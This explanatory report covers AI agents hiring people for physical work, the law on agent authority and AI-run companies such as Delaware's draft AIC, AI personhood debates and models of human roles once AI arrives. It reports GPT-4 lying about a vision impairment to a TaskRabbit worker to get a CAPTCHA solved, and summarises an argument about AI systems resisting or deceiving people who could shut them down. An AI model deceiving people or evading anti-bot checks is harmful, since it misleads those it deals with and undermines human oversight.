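An agent can get a physical job done without employees by paying for one errand at a time. The best-known early case is a test described in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). The model messaged a worker on the errand platform TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker then provided the answer. A researcher used the TaskRabbit website on the model's behalf, so the test showed that GPT-4 could persuade someone to help, but not that it could run the whole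 transaction.

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets people offer to do physical tasks for AI agents. It attracted much attention and many sign-ups, but sign-ups only show that people would like to be paid. A job posted by an agent may come from a company that wants a photograph of a person working for an AI. Reece Rogers, a Wired reporter, offered his services on the site and was recruited to promote AI start-ups. To establish real demand, we would need completed jobs with a payment record and a client who wanted the result itself rather than publicity.

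Luna's contractors come closer to this standard. The shop needed its walls painted, and visitors could see the result. Luna found the painters through Yelp, an ordinary directory, so AI clients may not need specialised sites. A painter who gets clear instructions by phone and a valid card payment can treat the agent like any other customer. This also makes it hard to count how many people already work for AI agents.

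An employee learns where the fuse box is and which supplier always arrives late. If an agent splits the job into errands and gives each one to a new person, it has to put all of that into the instructions, and it can't include what it has never seen.

### Why robots haven't taken over the physical work

Robots have worked for decades in factories, where engineers fix the position of every part in advance. A shop changes whenever a customer puts a mug back on the wrong shelf. A robot there has to recognise objects it has never seen, grip them without breaking them and avoid people.

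A language model is also too slow to control movement on its own. A cup that slides off a counter 90 centimetres high hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, and a single model call can take longer than that. Designers therefore often use a large model to choose the next step, such as "pick up the cup", and a faster controller to adjust the motors many times a second. The large model's plan helps only if the controller can carry it out.

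Planning is difficult too. *Butter-Bench*, a 2025 study by Andon Labs, tested language models as planners for a robot vacuum cleaner that had to help deliver butter to someone in an office. The tasks included finding the right package, noticing that the person had moved and waiting for confirmation of the pickup. The robot needed no hands, which removed most of the difficulty of movement, but the best model still completed 40% of the tasks, compared with an average of 95% for people. The models had most trouble planning routes in several steps and understanding the social situation. These scores are a year old, and newer models might do considerably better.

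Robots also have less training data. Language models could train on huge amounts of existing text, but recordings of hands at work rarely include the forces involved or the exact motor commands. Developers have to collect much of this data with real machines or in simulation, and a simulated cup may not slip the way a real one does. Failed attempts in the real world take time and break things, so a robot can't practise as freely as a model that writes code.

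Even a good robot might not save a shop much money at first. Andon Market pays someone $22 an hour to fill shelves, greet customers, watch for thieves and notice that what looks like a loose coaster is an electrical cover. If a robot filled the shelves, the shop would still need a person for everything else, and that person could have filled them during quiet hours. The shop would save much on wages only once machines could do enough of the job that nobody had to be there.

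## Institutional authority and legal standing

Luna chose the staff at Andon Market, but Andon Labs employs them and signed the lease. If the rent went unpaid, the landlord could sue Andon Labs but not Luna, because US courts don't recognise an AI system as a party. An embedded system has to get its authority from a person or organisation that the law recognises, however good its tools are.

### Access, permission and legal power

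In the workshop's order for 200 drawer runners, the system has access if its password works on the supplier's website. It has permission if the owner allows the purchase. It has legal power if placing the order changes other parties' rights and duties, so that the workshop owes the price and the supplier owes 200 runners. Programmers often use "authorised" for any of these, but a system can have one without the others.

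| What happens | Access | Permission | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner tells the system to order, but the password has expired | No | Yes | Yes |
| The system spends €900 with the usual supplier, who doesn't know that the owner set a limit of €600 | Yes | No | Probably |
| The system finds an old password for a different supplier, who knows that the owner places all orders there herself | Yes | No | Probably not |
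| The owner approves the order, but a court has just put an administrator in charge of the insolvent workshop | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

The €900 order probably binds the workshop because earlier orders through the same account gave the supplier good reason to trust this one. An order emailed after the password expired would have bound the workshop just as well.

The owner can end the system's access by changing a password, and withdraw its permission by telling it to stop ordering. Its legal power can be harder to end because it may depend on what the supplier believes. If she doesn't also tell the supplier, and the system orders anyway, she may have to pay.

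### How the law attributes a machine's acts

US law gives AI systems no legal personhood, so courts have to attribute everything an AI agent does to a person or a company (Hoppe 2026, *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*). Much of the relevant contract law is more than 25 years old. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person's review. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew about the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly stops courts from rejecting a contract just because an electronic agent helped form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

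Under these laws, nobody can reject an order just because no person looked at it, but the laws don't fully settle whose order it was. To decide that, lawyers often turn to the rules for human agents. An agent has actual authority if it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. It has apparent authority if the principal's own conduct leads the other party to reasonably believe that the agent may act. The principal can also ratify an unauthorised act afterwards, for example by keeping the goods.

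The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US case law, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, so they can't be agents in the legal sense. A court that asks about an AI system's authority is therefore reasoning by analogy. Suppose the system orders 20,000 runners instead of 200. If it is only a tool, the workshop has placed the order itself, and the owner has to argue that it was a mistake the supplier should have noticed. If the court borrows the rules for agents, it can ask instead whether the supplier had reason to think the workshop had authorised an order 100 times the usual size. The owner might escape the contract either way, but she would have to prove different things.

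A company can also be liable for what its software tells people, even when the software has no authority to make deals. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, finding that the customer had no reason to check one part of the website against another. He received about C$812, including interest and fees.

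Air Canada had to pay because a customer reasonably relied on wrong information from the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had no permission to change the refund policy, and the tribunal didn't find that it had changed it. The decision shows that a business gains little by blaming its software, though it comes from a small-claims body and doesn't bind other courts.

### When the system exceeds its mandate

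In the mandate, the owner specified the number, length and price of the drawer runners, but not whether the system could accept a 12-month supply agreement to get a discount. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals that designers give AI systems to incomplete contracts, since nobody can specify in advance what an agent should do in every situation. Many disputes about a mandate will concern such gaps, where the instructions neither allowed nor forbade what the system did.

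If the system exceeds its limits, the workshop may still be bound through apparent authority, or the owner may ratify the deal. Otherwise there is no contract, and the supplier takes back the runners. If a human purchasing manager had ignored instructions, the workshop could claim its loss from the manager. If the manager had no authority at all, the supplier could often sue the manager personally for claiming to have it. An AI system owes no duties and owns nothing, so the loss stays with the workshop or the supplier unless a contract shifts it to the software company.

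Courts also have to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract, because a court may cancel a contract if one party knowingly took advantage of the other's mistake. In 2017 a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, cut off its price data. A trading program run by a company called B2C2 then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued. In 2020 the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind when he wrote the program. He had set a very high fallback price in case the market data failed, but not in order to exploit someone's mistake, so the trades stood.

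That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules. It is much less useful for a language model that accepts a suspiciously good offer, because no programmer chose the price or thought about that kind of offer. The court would need to attribute knowledge some other way, perhaps based on the model's input or on what a careful buyer would have noticed.

### Companies without members

Company law might let an AI system gain most of the powers of a legal person without a new statute. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a method in a series of papers from 2014. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and normally don't have to pay its debts.

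A woman forms an LLC with herself as the only member and signs an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever a particular AI system decides. She transfers the system and some money to the company, then withdraws. If the agreement validly provides that the company continues without members, the company can own property and make contracts, and no human has the right to overrule the system. In law, the company is the legal person and the system is its property, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this arrangement from one in which the system was itself the legal person.

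Gervais and Nay (2023), in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law*, agree that some US states allow an LLC with no members, for example after all its members have died, though legislators probably weren't thinking of AI. They add that one permissive state could be enough. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it is run. But other states can still apply their own rules on licences, taxes and injuries to third parties.

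Matthew Scherer argues that Bayern misreads the statutes. In his view, the rules that let an LLC continue after its last member leaves give heirs and creditors time to sort out its affairs, and a court is unlikely to let someone use them to create a permanent company without owners. Lynn LoPucki accepts that the method could work and is alarmed by it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), he warns that such companies could be useful to criminals, and that states competing for registration fees have little reason to ban them. No court has yet ruled on a memberless company run by software, so the disagreement is about how judges would read a few clauses.

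A May 2026 claim that an agent called Manfred had formed a company, Aineko LLC, is best treated as unverified. The names come from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which Manfred Macx owns a robot cat called Aineko. An entry in a state register would confirm only that the company exists, because a filing office mainly checks the form and the fee. The entry wouldn't show who the members are, or whether the agent decided to form the company or a person told it to. US companies usually need a federal tax number to open a bank account, and the application has to name a responsible individual. That name and the operating agreement would be much better evidence of who controls Aineko than the agent's own description.

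### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Delaware is considering a new type of company designed to be managed by AI. In July 2025 the governor signed the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7* (2025), which directed the state's AI Commission to develop a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules, for AI agents. The draft bill that followed, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated June 2, 2026. Cawley's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (2026) reported on the same proposal in November.

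The bill would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have exactly one member, which puts in the money, and one manager, which must be an AI agent. Chapter 81 of the draft would allow a human member, but only a Delaware company or similar entity could apply to join the trial. If the AI manager is gone, the member must name a new one within 30 days and run the business itself in the meantime. The member can change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training" without amending the operating agreement, as long as the agreement's summary of them remains correct. An AIC could therefore keep its name, contracts and debts through a change of model.

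The most important provision on authority is section 81-301: "The manager is an agent of the AIC." It would make a program an agent, a status the *Restatement* denies it, so a contract within the manager's authority would bind the AIC without any need for an analogy to agency. The manager must record every action it takes.

Section 81-103 of the draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person could have foreseen. Taken literally, this knowledge rule is strict, because a model trained on much of the internet can derive an enormous number of facts, including many it wouldn't bring up during a purchase. A court would also start by presuming that an agent knew a figure its memory search had found, even if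 the agent ignored it, as some did in the refund experiments.

#### The agent's powers under the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) announced the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, writing that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". John Nay runs Norm Ai, a legal AI company, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* likewise reports that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits. Under the June draft, however, the company owns the assets, and "only the member" may start a lawsuit in its name (section 81-702). An agent whose client refused to pay would have to persuade the member to sue.

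The draft also blocks Bayern's method. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and the operating agreement can't change this. One AIC can't be the member of another. The text doesn't expressly bar an ordinary LLC owned by an AIC from being the member, so the officials who approve applications would have to prevent a chain of companies with no human at the end.

The draft would let AICs trade only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. On this wording, an AIC could sell translations to a law firm but not to a student. The agent could still harm people outside the deal, for instance by publishing false claims about them.

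#### Who pays when something goes wrong

The AIC's debts belong to the AIC alone. The member isn't liable for what the AIC does merely because it owns or controls the company, provided that the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time. To qualify, the AIC must have enough capital for its business, be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and have the minimum capital set by the Secretary of State. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities plus that minimum, and it must hold at least the minimum in cash or its equivalent. The member is liable if it used the AIC for fraud or a willful violation of law, or let it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

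Suppose the minimum is $100,000. An AIC with $150,000 in cash and $30,000 in debts passes the numerical tests, since $150,000 is more than $30,000 + $100,000. Its agent then makes an error that costs a client $2 million. If the liability shield holds, the client can collect at most $150,000, and has to share that with the other creditors.

However, the client could argue that $150,000 was never enough capital for a business that could cause such a loss. Sections 81-402 and 81-403 of the draft might help the client even more. The first obliges the member to add money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the second lets creditors enforce this duty. A judgment for $2 million would leave the AIC far below the required level, so these sections, read literally, could make the member pay for most of the loss that section 81-303 protects it from. The legislature would need to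 clarify this, because a company can't sensibly decide whether to join the trial without knowing whether it risks $150,000 or $2 million.

#### Supervision

A committee would admit companies to the trial. Its ten voting members include the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court. An applicant can ask for exemptions from particular Delaware laws, but not from criminal or consumer protection law, and the agency responsible for a rule can refuse. Each test can last up to 24 months, and the act expires after 36 months unless legislators extend it. The applicant must swear that it can shut its agent down, and the Secretary of State can suspend a test immediately.

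Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that this would make an agent's conduct "visible, traceable, and accountable". But the public would see little of it. Records that companies submit to the officials would not be public, and committee members would have to keep them confidential. The committee would have to publish a final report, but the draft doesn't require it to release the agents' logs. Companies couldn't appeal the committee's decisions in court.

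#### Supporters, critics and status

Supporters note that agents are already trading. They argue that without a legal way to operate in the United States, such businesses will move offshore or onto anonymous networks that courts can't reach. Spotlight Delaware quotes the bill's main drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who compares the liability shield to that of any LLC. The state also has a financial interest, since company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and each AIC would pay $1,000 annually.

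Critics doubt that anyone needs the new company form, since an ordinary company can already use AI agents. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about companies outsourcing their liability. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), state legislator Frank Burns thinks the liability shield will encourage companies to use riskier models. Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls, not to remove it.

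The criticism has some force because a human manager of an ordinary LLC who negligently injures someone is personally liable, even though the owners aren't. In an AIC, the manager is software, so there may be nobody to sue except a company with limited funds. The capital requirement is supposed to make up for this, but how well it does so depends on the minimum amount, which nobody has set yet.

The process has also drawn criticism. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme announced it with the founder of a company helping to build it. Delaware Public Media reports that the state paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September. In late October James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House oversight committee, demanded the state's documents on the plan by November 9. He is concerned that the plan could protect "powerful AI companies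 and their investors", WHYY reports in *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. His inquiry may not continue, because his party loses control of the House on January 3, 2027, according to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026).

No AIC can exist yet. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reported on November 30 that the bill is on hold until the legislature returns in January 2027. It needs a three-fifths vote in each house because it creates a tax, and legislators may change any of the clauses above.

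### Ministers and board members

A title can give an AI system influence without giving it legal power. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a system called Diella as a minister who would take over public tenders and rid them of corruption. Until then Diella had been an assistant that helped people obtain documents on the government's website.

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible for parliament, and therefore to be adult citizens. The president's decree avoided this requirement by making Prime Minister Rama responsible for creating and running a virtual minister, Diella, so the new legal power went to him. Parliament can question him about a tender and vote him out, and officials at the purchasing body still have to sign the contract. Diella can have great influence if those officials routinely adopt its assessments, but they would still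 be using their own legal power.

In October 2025 Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", assistants for his party's members of parliament. Two months later, an Albanian court put the head of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest while prosecutors investigated suspected tender-rigging. The allegations were about people's conduct rather than Diella's decisions, but they illustrate a weakness in the plan. Even if software scores every bid, people choose the software, write the criteria and decide which documents it receives. A series of tenders in which Diella's assessment prevailed over the officials' choice would be better evidence that it had real authority.

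Companies have made similar announcements. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, said it had appointed an algorithm called VITAL to its board. The human directors had agreed not to invest without consulting its analysis, which gave it something close to a veto, although it had no legal seat on the board. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC described its system, Aiden Insight, as a non-voting observer. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced in 2025 that a system called SKAI would have a vote.

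Besides voting, directors owe the company loyalty and care, and shareholders can sue them if they fail in these duties. A board can count a system's output as a vote if the law allows, but it can't transfer the duties to the system. This problem doesn't arise in ordinary Delaware corporations, because state law requires every director to be a natural person. Delaware would therefore require AI as the manager of an AIC while barring it from a corporation's board. According to Morrison Foerster, a law in effect since April 2026 also prevents the state from licensing any nonhuman entity as a nurse, physician or physician assistant.

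### Should AI systems have legal standing of their own?

Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately. A company can own land but can't vote. In maritime law, a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself, and the court can seize and sell the ship. The dispute over AI personhood is mostly about whether AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue in their own right.

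#### The case for standing

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that these rights would protect humans. They consider an AI system whose goals conflict with those of humans. If humans can switch it off or take whatever it produces, it has little to lose by resisting or deceiving them, and humans who expect this have reason to act first. Both sides would do better in peace, but neither can rely on the other. Promising to treat the system kindly doesn't solve the problem, because the system cannot enforce the promise.

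Enforceable contracts could change this by making cooperation worth more over time. In a simplified version, each side gains s per year from trade, values each year at δ times the one before, and could gain g once by turning on the other and ending the trade. Cooperation is better for it if

s / (1 − δ) > g

With s = 1 and δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10, which is more than a one-off gain of 8. If the system can't own its earnings or collect a debt, its s is close to zero, and even a small g exceeds the value of cooperation. The argument weakens if the system becomes so powerful that g is very large, or if it stops needing anything that humans sell. It also requires courts that would rule against a human in favour of a machine.

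One argument for letting an AI system own assets is that a court could seize them to compensate people the system injures. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers systems for which suing the owner is no use because no one behind them can be traced or reached. The owner may have died, disappeared or be in a country outside the courts' reach. Pearson asks whether requiring such agents to hold capital would make them more careful, but does not recommend the requirement.

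#### The case against

Opponents argue that personhood would mostly benefit the people who make and own the machines. After the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that lawmakers consider "electronic personhood" for advanced robots, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, partly because manufacturers could use that status to escape responsibility. A company could put a risky system into a legal shell with little money, collect the profits and let the shell go bankrupt.

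The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem. An actor with few assets has too little reason to be careful, because it can't lose more than it has. Suppose an AI system runs a 1% risk of causing €2 million of damage, and a €1,000 check would remove the risk. The check prevents an expected loss of €20,000. But if the system owns only €50,000, its own expected loss is €500, so it saves money by skipping the check. It would need to have at least €100,000 at stake for the check to be worth the cost. A higher capital requirement helps, but Pearson notes that if the requirement is too high, agents will operate where it doesn't apply.

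Others doubt that a penalty would influence an AI system at all. Pearson cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who asks what we could do to something with no money to lose and no body to imprison. Harari was responding to a 2026 proposal by Argentina's president, Javier Milei, to let AI agents own and run companies. Legal standing could give an AI system money to lose, but a fine would influence the system only if it valued that money. The simulated agents that lent each other energy offer slight support for this. They almost stopped lending once an empty balance had no consequences, but the study didn't test fines.

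A penalty also has to reach whatever made the decision. By the time a court fines the workshop's system, the owner may have replaced the model responsible. Pearson describes a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Goldstein and Salib for an "Algorithmic Corporation". An authority would issue the corporation a digital certificate tied to a secret key, and whatever signed with that key would act for the corporation. This gives creditors something stable to pursue without anyone having to count AI systems. But if the key passed from a careless model to a careful one the day before the fine, the careful one would lose the money. The proposal also assumes an identifiable human owner, which Pearson's untethered agents lack.

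#### Compensation and deterrence

The objections about identity and motivation apply to deterrence much more than to compensation. A court can sell a ship to pay creditors even though the ship can't be deterred. Likewise, a victim can collect from an AI system's account even if the model that caused the damage no longer exists, as long as the account holds enough money and a court can reach it.

If the aim is compensation and a responsible person or company is available, lawmakers have simpler options. They could make the operator pay for all damage, or require insurance, as many countries do for cars. A separate legal person wouldn't help the victim in that case and may reduce what the victim can collect. Legal standing is more useful when no operator can be found, but the AIC wouldn't help then because it can't exist without a member.

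An untethered agent would also have to register. Pearson discusses the economist Shruti Rajagopalan's idea of treating an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, so that any law-abiding company could refuse to serve it. Sellers of computing power could check registrations first, since every agent needs computing power. Agents could still use stolen credentials or privately owned hardware, or pay a human to open an account for them. Someone dealing with that account would see an ordinary customer with a name and a passport, and the law would treat the human as the owner of the money.

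Governments differ on the legal status of AI systems. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, and legislators in other states have proposed them. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants to go further than Delaware. A ban on personhood doesn't stop a company from letting an AI system make all the company's decisions, as long as a human still owns the company and signs where the law requires a signature.

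## Humans as the general-purpose cognitive layer, and what changes

Besides owning companies and signing for them, people help institutions deal with situations nobody planned for. Machines, money and written rules can't do this alone. A saw cuts whichever board is on the table, a bank transfer goes to whichever account number someone typed in, and a rule covers only the cases its author thought of.

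### What people do for institutions

Before the furniture workshop had an AI system, a customer might have asked for a table "in the same oak as last time, or something close", and the carpenter would have had to decide whether ash was close enough. The bookkeeper copied timber prices from emails into the accounts program because the two programs didn't share data. When 190 drawer runners arrived instead of 200, the bookkeeper decided whether to complain. The owner chose to make fewer stools and more tables, though no procedure required it. If the owner had asked the bookkeeper to backdate an invoice, the bookkeeper could have refused.

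These people interpreted unclear cases, carried information between systems, handled exceptions, set aims and refused orders. One person can do all of this within an hour, without new training. An institution's general-purpose cognitive layer is the part that interprets, judges and handles whatever its fixed procedures don't cover. Software has followed procedures for decades, but until recently only humans could do the rest.

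The need for such people helps explain why firms have employees at all. Serôdio's *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* describes how merchants in early industrial England gave wool to spinners and weavers in their cottages and paid them by the piece. A merchant could write a price per yard into the contract, but not instructions for setting a new machine or judging a fibre. Factories dealt with this by bringing workers and supervisors under one roof. On this view, a wage pays for a worker's willingness to take direction on problems that nobody can specify in advance.

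Employers don't pay anyone to refuse orders, but the chance that employees will refuse limits what an organisation can do. A fraud that needs fifty people's cooperation is much harder to carry out than one that needs only one person's, because any of the fifty might say no or call the police.

### Passing exceptions upward

Organisations usually save their most knowledgeable people for the hardest cases. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, wrote in 1924 that routine details "never get up to us". The economist Luis Garicano turned this idea into a mathematical model, the knowledge hierarchy, in 2000. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a later version of that model.

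Each person in the model has a level of knowledge z between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems they can solve alone. A solved problem is worth 1 and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable person, the solver, and each question takes up a fraction h of the solver's time. Workers with knowledge z get stuck on a share 1 − z of their problems, so one solver can support

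n = 1 / (h(1 − z))

workers. If each question takes half a unit of the solver's time and the workers can solve half of their problems, n is 4. Suppose the solver can handle 90% of all problems. Working separately, the five people would solve 4 × 0.5 + 0.9 = 2.9 problems per unit of time. With the solver answering questions full-time, the four workers solve 4 × 0.9 = 3.6.

Ide and Talamàs then introduce AI agents that all have the same knowledge, z_AI, which is below 1. Each agent uses one unit of computing power and can perfectly replace a human with the same knowledge. There is more computing power than human time can make use of, but humans and AI agents together still can't attempt every problem worth attempting, so nobody is unemployed. Firms have at most two layers and compete until they make no profit.

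An autonomous AI agent in this model can do a worker's job or a solver's, while an advisory one can only answer questions, so a human has to start every task. This difference has a large effect on pay. The table gives earnings per unit of time, calculated from the model's equations for two of its examples. In both, knowledge is spread evenly across the population and h is 0.5.

| | Least knowledgeable person (z = 0) | Most knowledgeable person (z = 1) |
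|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 42.5% of problems | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 85% | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Advisory AI that solves 42.5% | 0.43 | 1.56 |
| Advisory AI that solves 85% | 0.85 | 1.24 |

Experts do best with autonomous AI because it gives them an unlimited supply of cheap workers to support, while beginners do best with advisory AI because it helps them without competing for their work. For example, suppose a beginner asks the 85% system about every problem. If the system is autonomous, it could earn 0.85 working alone, so half a unit of its time costs about 0.43, and the beginner keeps the other half of the 0.85. If it is advisory, some compute would otherwise be unused, so its price falls to zero and the beginner keeps the full 0.85.

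A weak autonomous system hurts beginners by leaving them with less knowledgeable helpers. Without AI, the least knowledgeable worker gets help from someone who can solve 76% of problems. Once the best experts switch to supporting AI workers, the helper can solve only 53%. People whose knowledge equals the AI's are always worse off with autonomous AI. With the 85% system, their pay falls from 1.00 to 0.85.

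Total output is higher with autonomous AI because advisory AI leaves some compute idle. A government that required a human to start every task would reduce inequality but make the economy poorer, at least in this model. Ide and Talamàs use the distinction between advisory and autonomous AI to explain why studies of AI at work seem to disagree. An AI assistant in a customer support centre helped the least skilled staff most, which fits advisory AI. After the release of ChatGPT, adverts for entry-level office jobs fell while adverts for executives rose, which fits weak autonomous AI.

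#### When there isn't enough work to go round

The absence of unemployment comes from the assumption that problems are more plentiful than compute. Ide and Talamàs find that if compute outgrows the supply of problems, everyone less knowledgeable than an autonomous AI loses their job. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, asks what would keep the supply of problems growing. He assumes that turning a messy need into a task an AI can attempt has a cost C, which includes describing the job, finding the data and verifying the result. If C is below z_AI, firms keep creating tasks until compute is scarce again, and its price settles at

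r = z_AI − C

Suppose the AI solves 80% of tasks. If C is 0.3, compute costs 0.5, and people still earn something by saving compute. If C is 0.9, nobody creates new tasks, compute is free, and the AI does all the existing work that people below its level used to do.

Garicano finds that if every task needs some human act, there is no unemployment even when compute is free. His example is radiology. AI systems were beating radiologists on some image-reading tests by 2017, but demand and pay for radiologists have reached record highs because liability and the variety of real cases keep a person involved in each one.

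Neither model accounts for AI systems that don't recognise when they need help, a problem that the AI-run shops had repeatedly. Agents in a knowledge hierarchy know when they are stuck, so they pass only the hard cases up to the expert. Luna, the AI manager of Andon Market, didn't detect that its staff schedule was wrong, so it had no reason to ask anyone. If an AI system can't recognise its own exceptions, somebody has to check the ordinary cases too, and the hierarchy saves the expert much less time than it was supposed to.

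### Where the human step sets the pace

Suppose a quote for a fitted kitchen takes the workshop 100 minutes, of which 80 go on drafting it and 20 on checking it. If a model drafts instantly and a person still does the checking, each quote takes 20 minutes. The process is now five times as fast, and no better model can speed it up further. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction c of the work stays at human speed and the rest becomes k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

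1 / (c + (1 − c)/k)

If c is 0.2, drafting ten times as fast makes the process 3.6 times as fast, and drafting a hundred times as fast makes it only 4.8 times as fast.

The remaining human step also becomes more valuable. An hour of the estimator's time used to produce 0.6 quotes and now produces three. Serôdio notes that improving the quality of the other steps can have a similar effect, because a product's value often depends on every step going well. Suppose a kitchen fits only when both the drawing and the measurements are right, and each is right 80% of the time. Improving the measurements to 90% adds 8 percentage points to the success rate. Once the drawings are always right, the same improvement adds 10.

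This doesn't guarantee the estimator a job. Thirty quotes a week used to take 50 hours and now take ten, so the workshop would need five times as many requests to keep her as busy as before. Her pay also depends on how many other people can check a quote. Serôdio points out that wages tend to rise and employment to fall if AI takes over the easy parts of a job, while wages tend to fall and employment to rise if it takes over the parts that require expertise.

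#### Code review at one company

A business can also get past the limit by checking less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the engineers' productivity within a year, measured by pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

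The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. He et al. compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and with colleagues in the same month, and estimated that AI itself multiplied output by about 1.5. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using the tools, then kept growing with use. The pull requests also became larger, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

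Reviewing didn't keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The fall in the share of pull requests reviewed by a human, from 89% to 68%, understates the change because the total also grew 3.1-fold. The number that no human reviewed grew roughly ninefold (3.1 × 32% compared with 11%).

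It is less clear whether this did any harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did a rough measure of follow-up fixes. Perhaps many of the old reviews weren't catching much, or perhaps the defects take longer to show up. A reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment. He and colleagues see no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but caution that their measures miss security problems, outages and code that nobody understands well enough to maintain. They also didn't measure how much the extra code accomplished, so a doubling of pull requests doesn't show that value to customers doubled. The company had many new projects and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so its gains are closer to an upper bound than to an average.

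The MIT researcher Christian Catalini expects the same squeeze across the economy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the limit on growth is the cost of human verification, not of automation. According to MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), Catalini worries about a "hollow economy" in which firms use AI agents that score well on visible measures such as speed, while unchecked errors accumulate. The firms save the cost of checking, but other people bear much of the risk.

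Automated review could weaken this argument. If a second model catches most of the first's mistakes, the human share of the work can fall from 20% to 5%, and the limit rises from five times to twenty times. But models often share blind spots, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did in Anthropic's shop experiment, so someone still has to find out how much the second model misses.

### Roles for people, and when they become nominal

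People can keep a place in an institution without having much influence on what it does. A person who approves everything an AI system proposes is still formally in charge, but the outcome would be the same without them. How to avoid this depends on the role.

| Role | What the person does | What the role needs to be more than nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Doer | Carries out part of the task | A part that affects the result, and enough practice to stay good at it |
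| Supervisor | Sets limits for the system and steps in when needed | Timely information, the power to change or stop the work, and few enough systems to follow |
| Verifier | Checks the output | Enough time per item, evidence from outside the system, and freedom to reject |
| Owner | Takes the profit and chooses who runs the business | Accounts they can understand, and a workable replacement for the current manager |
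| Legal signatory | Takes on obligations for the organisation | Knowledge of what they are signing, a real choice not to sign, and something to lose |
| Physical hand | Does what the system has no body to do | Enough understanding to spot a bad instruction, and protection if they ignore it |

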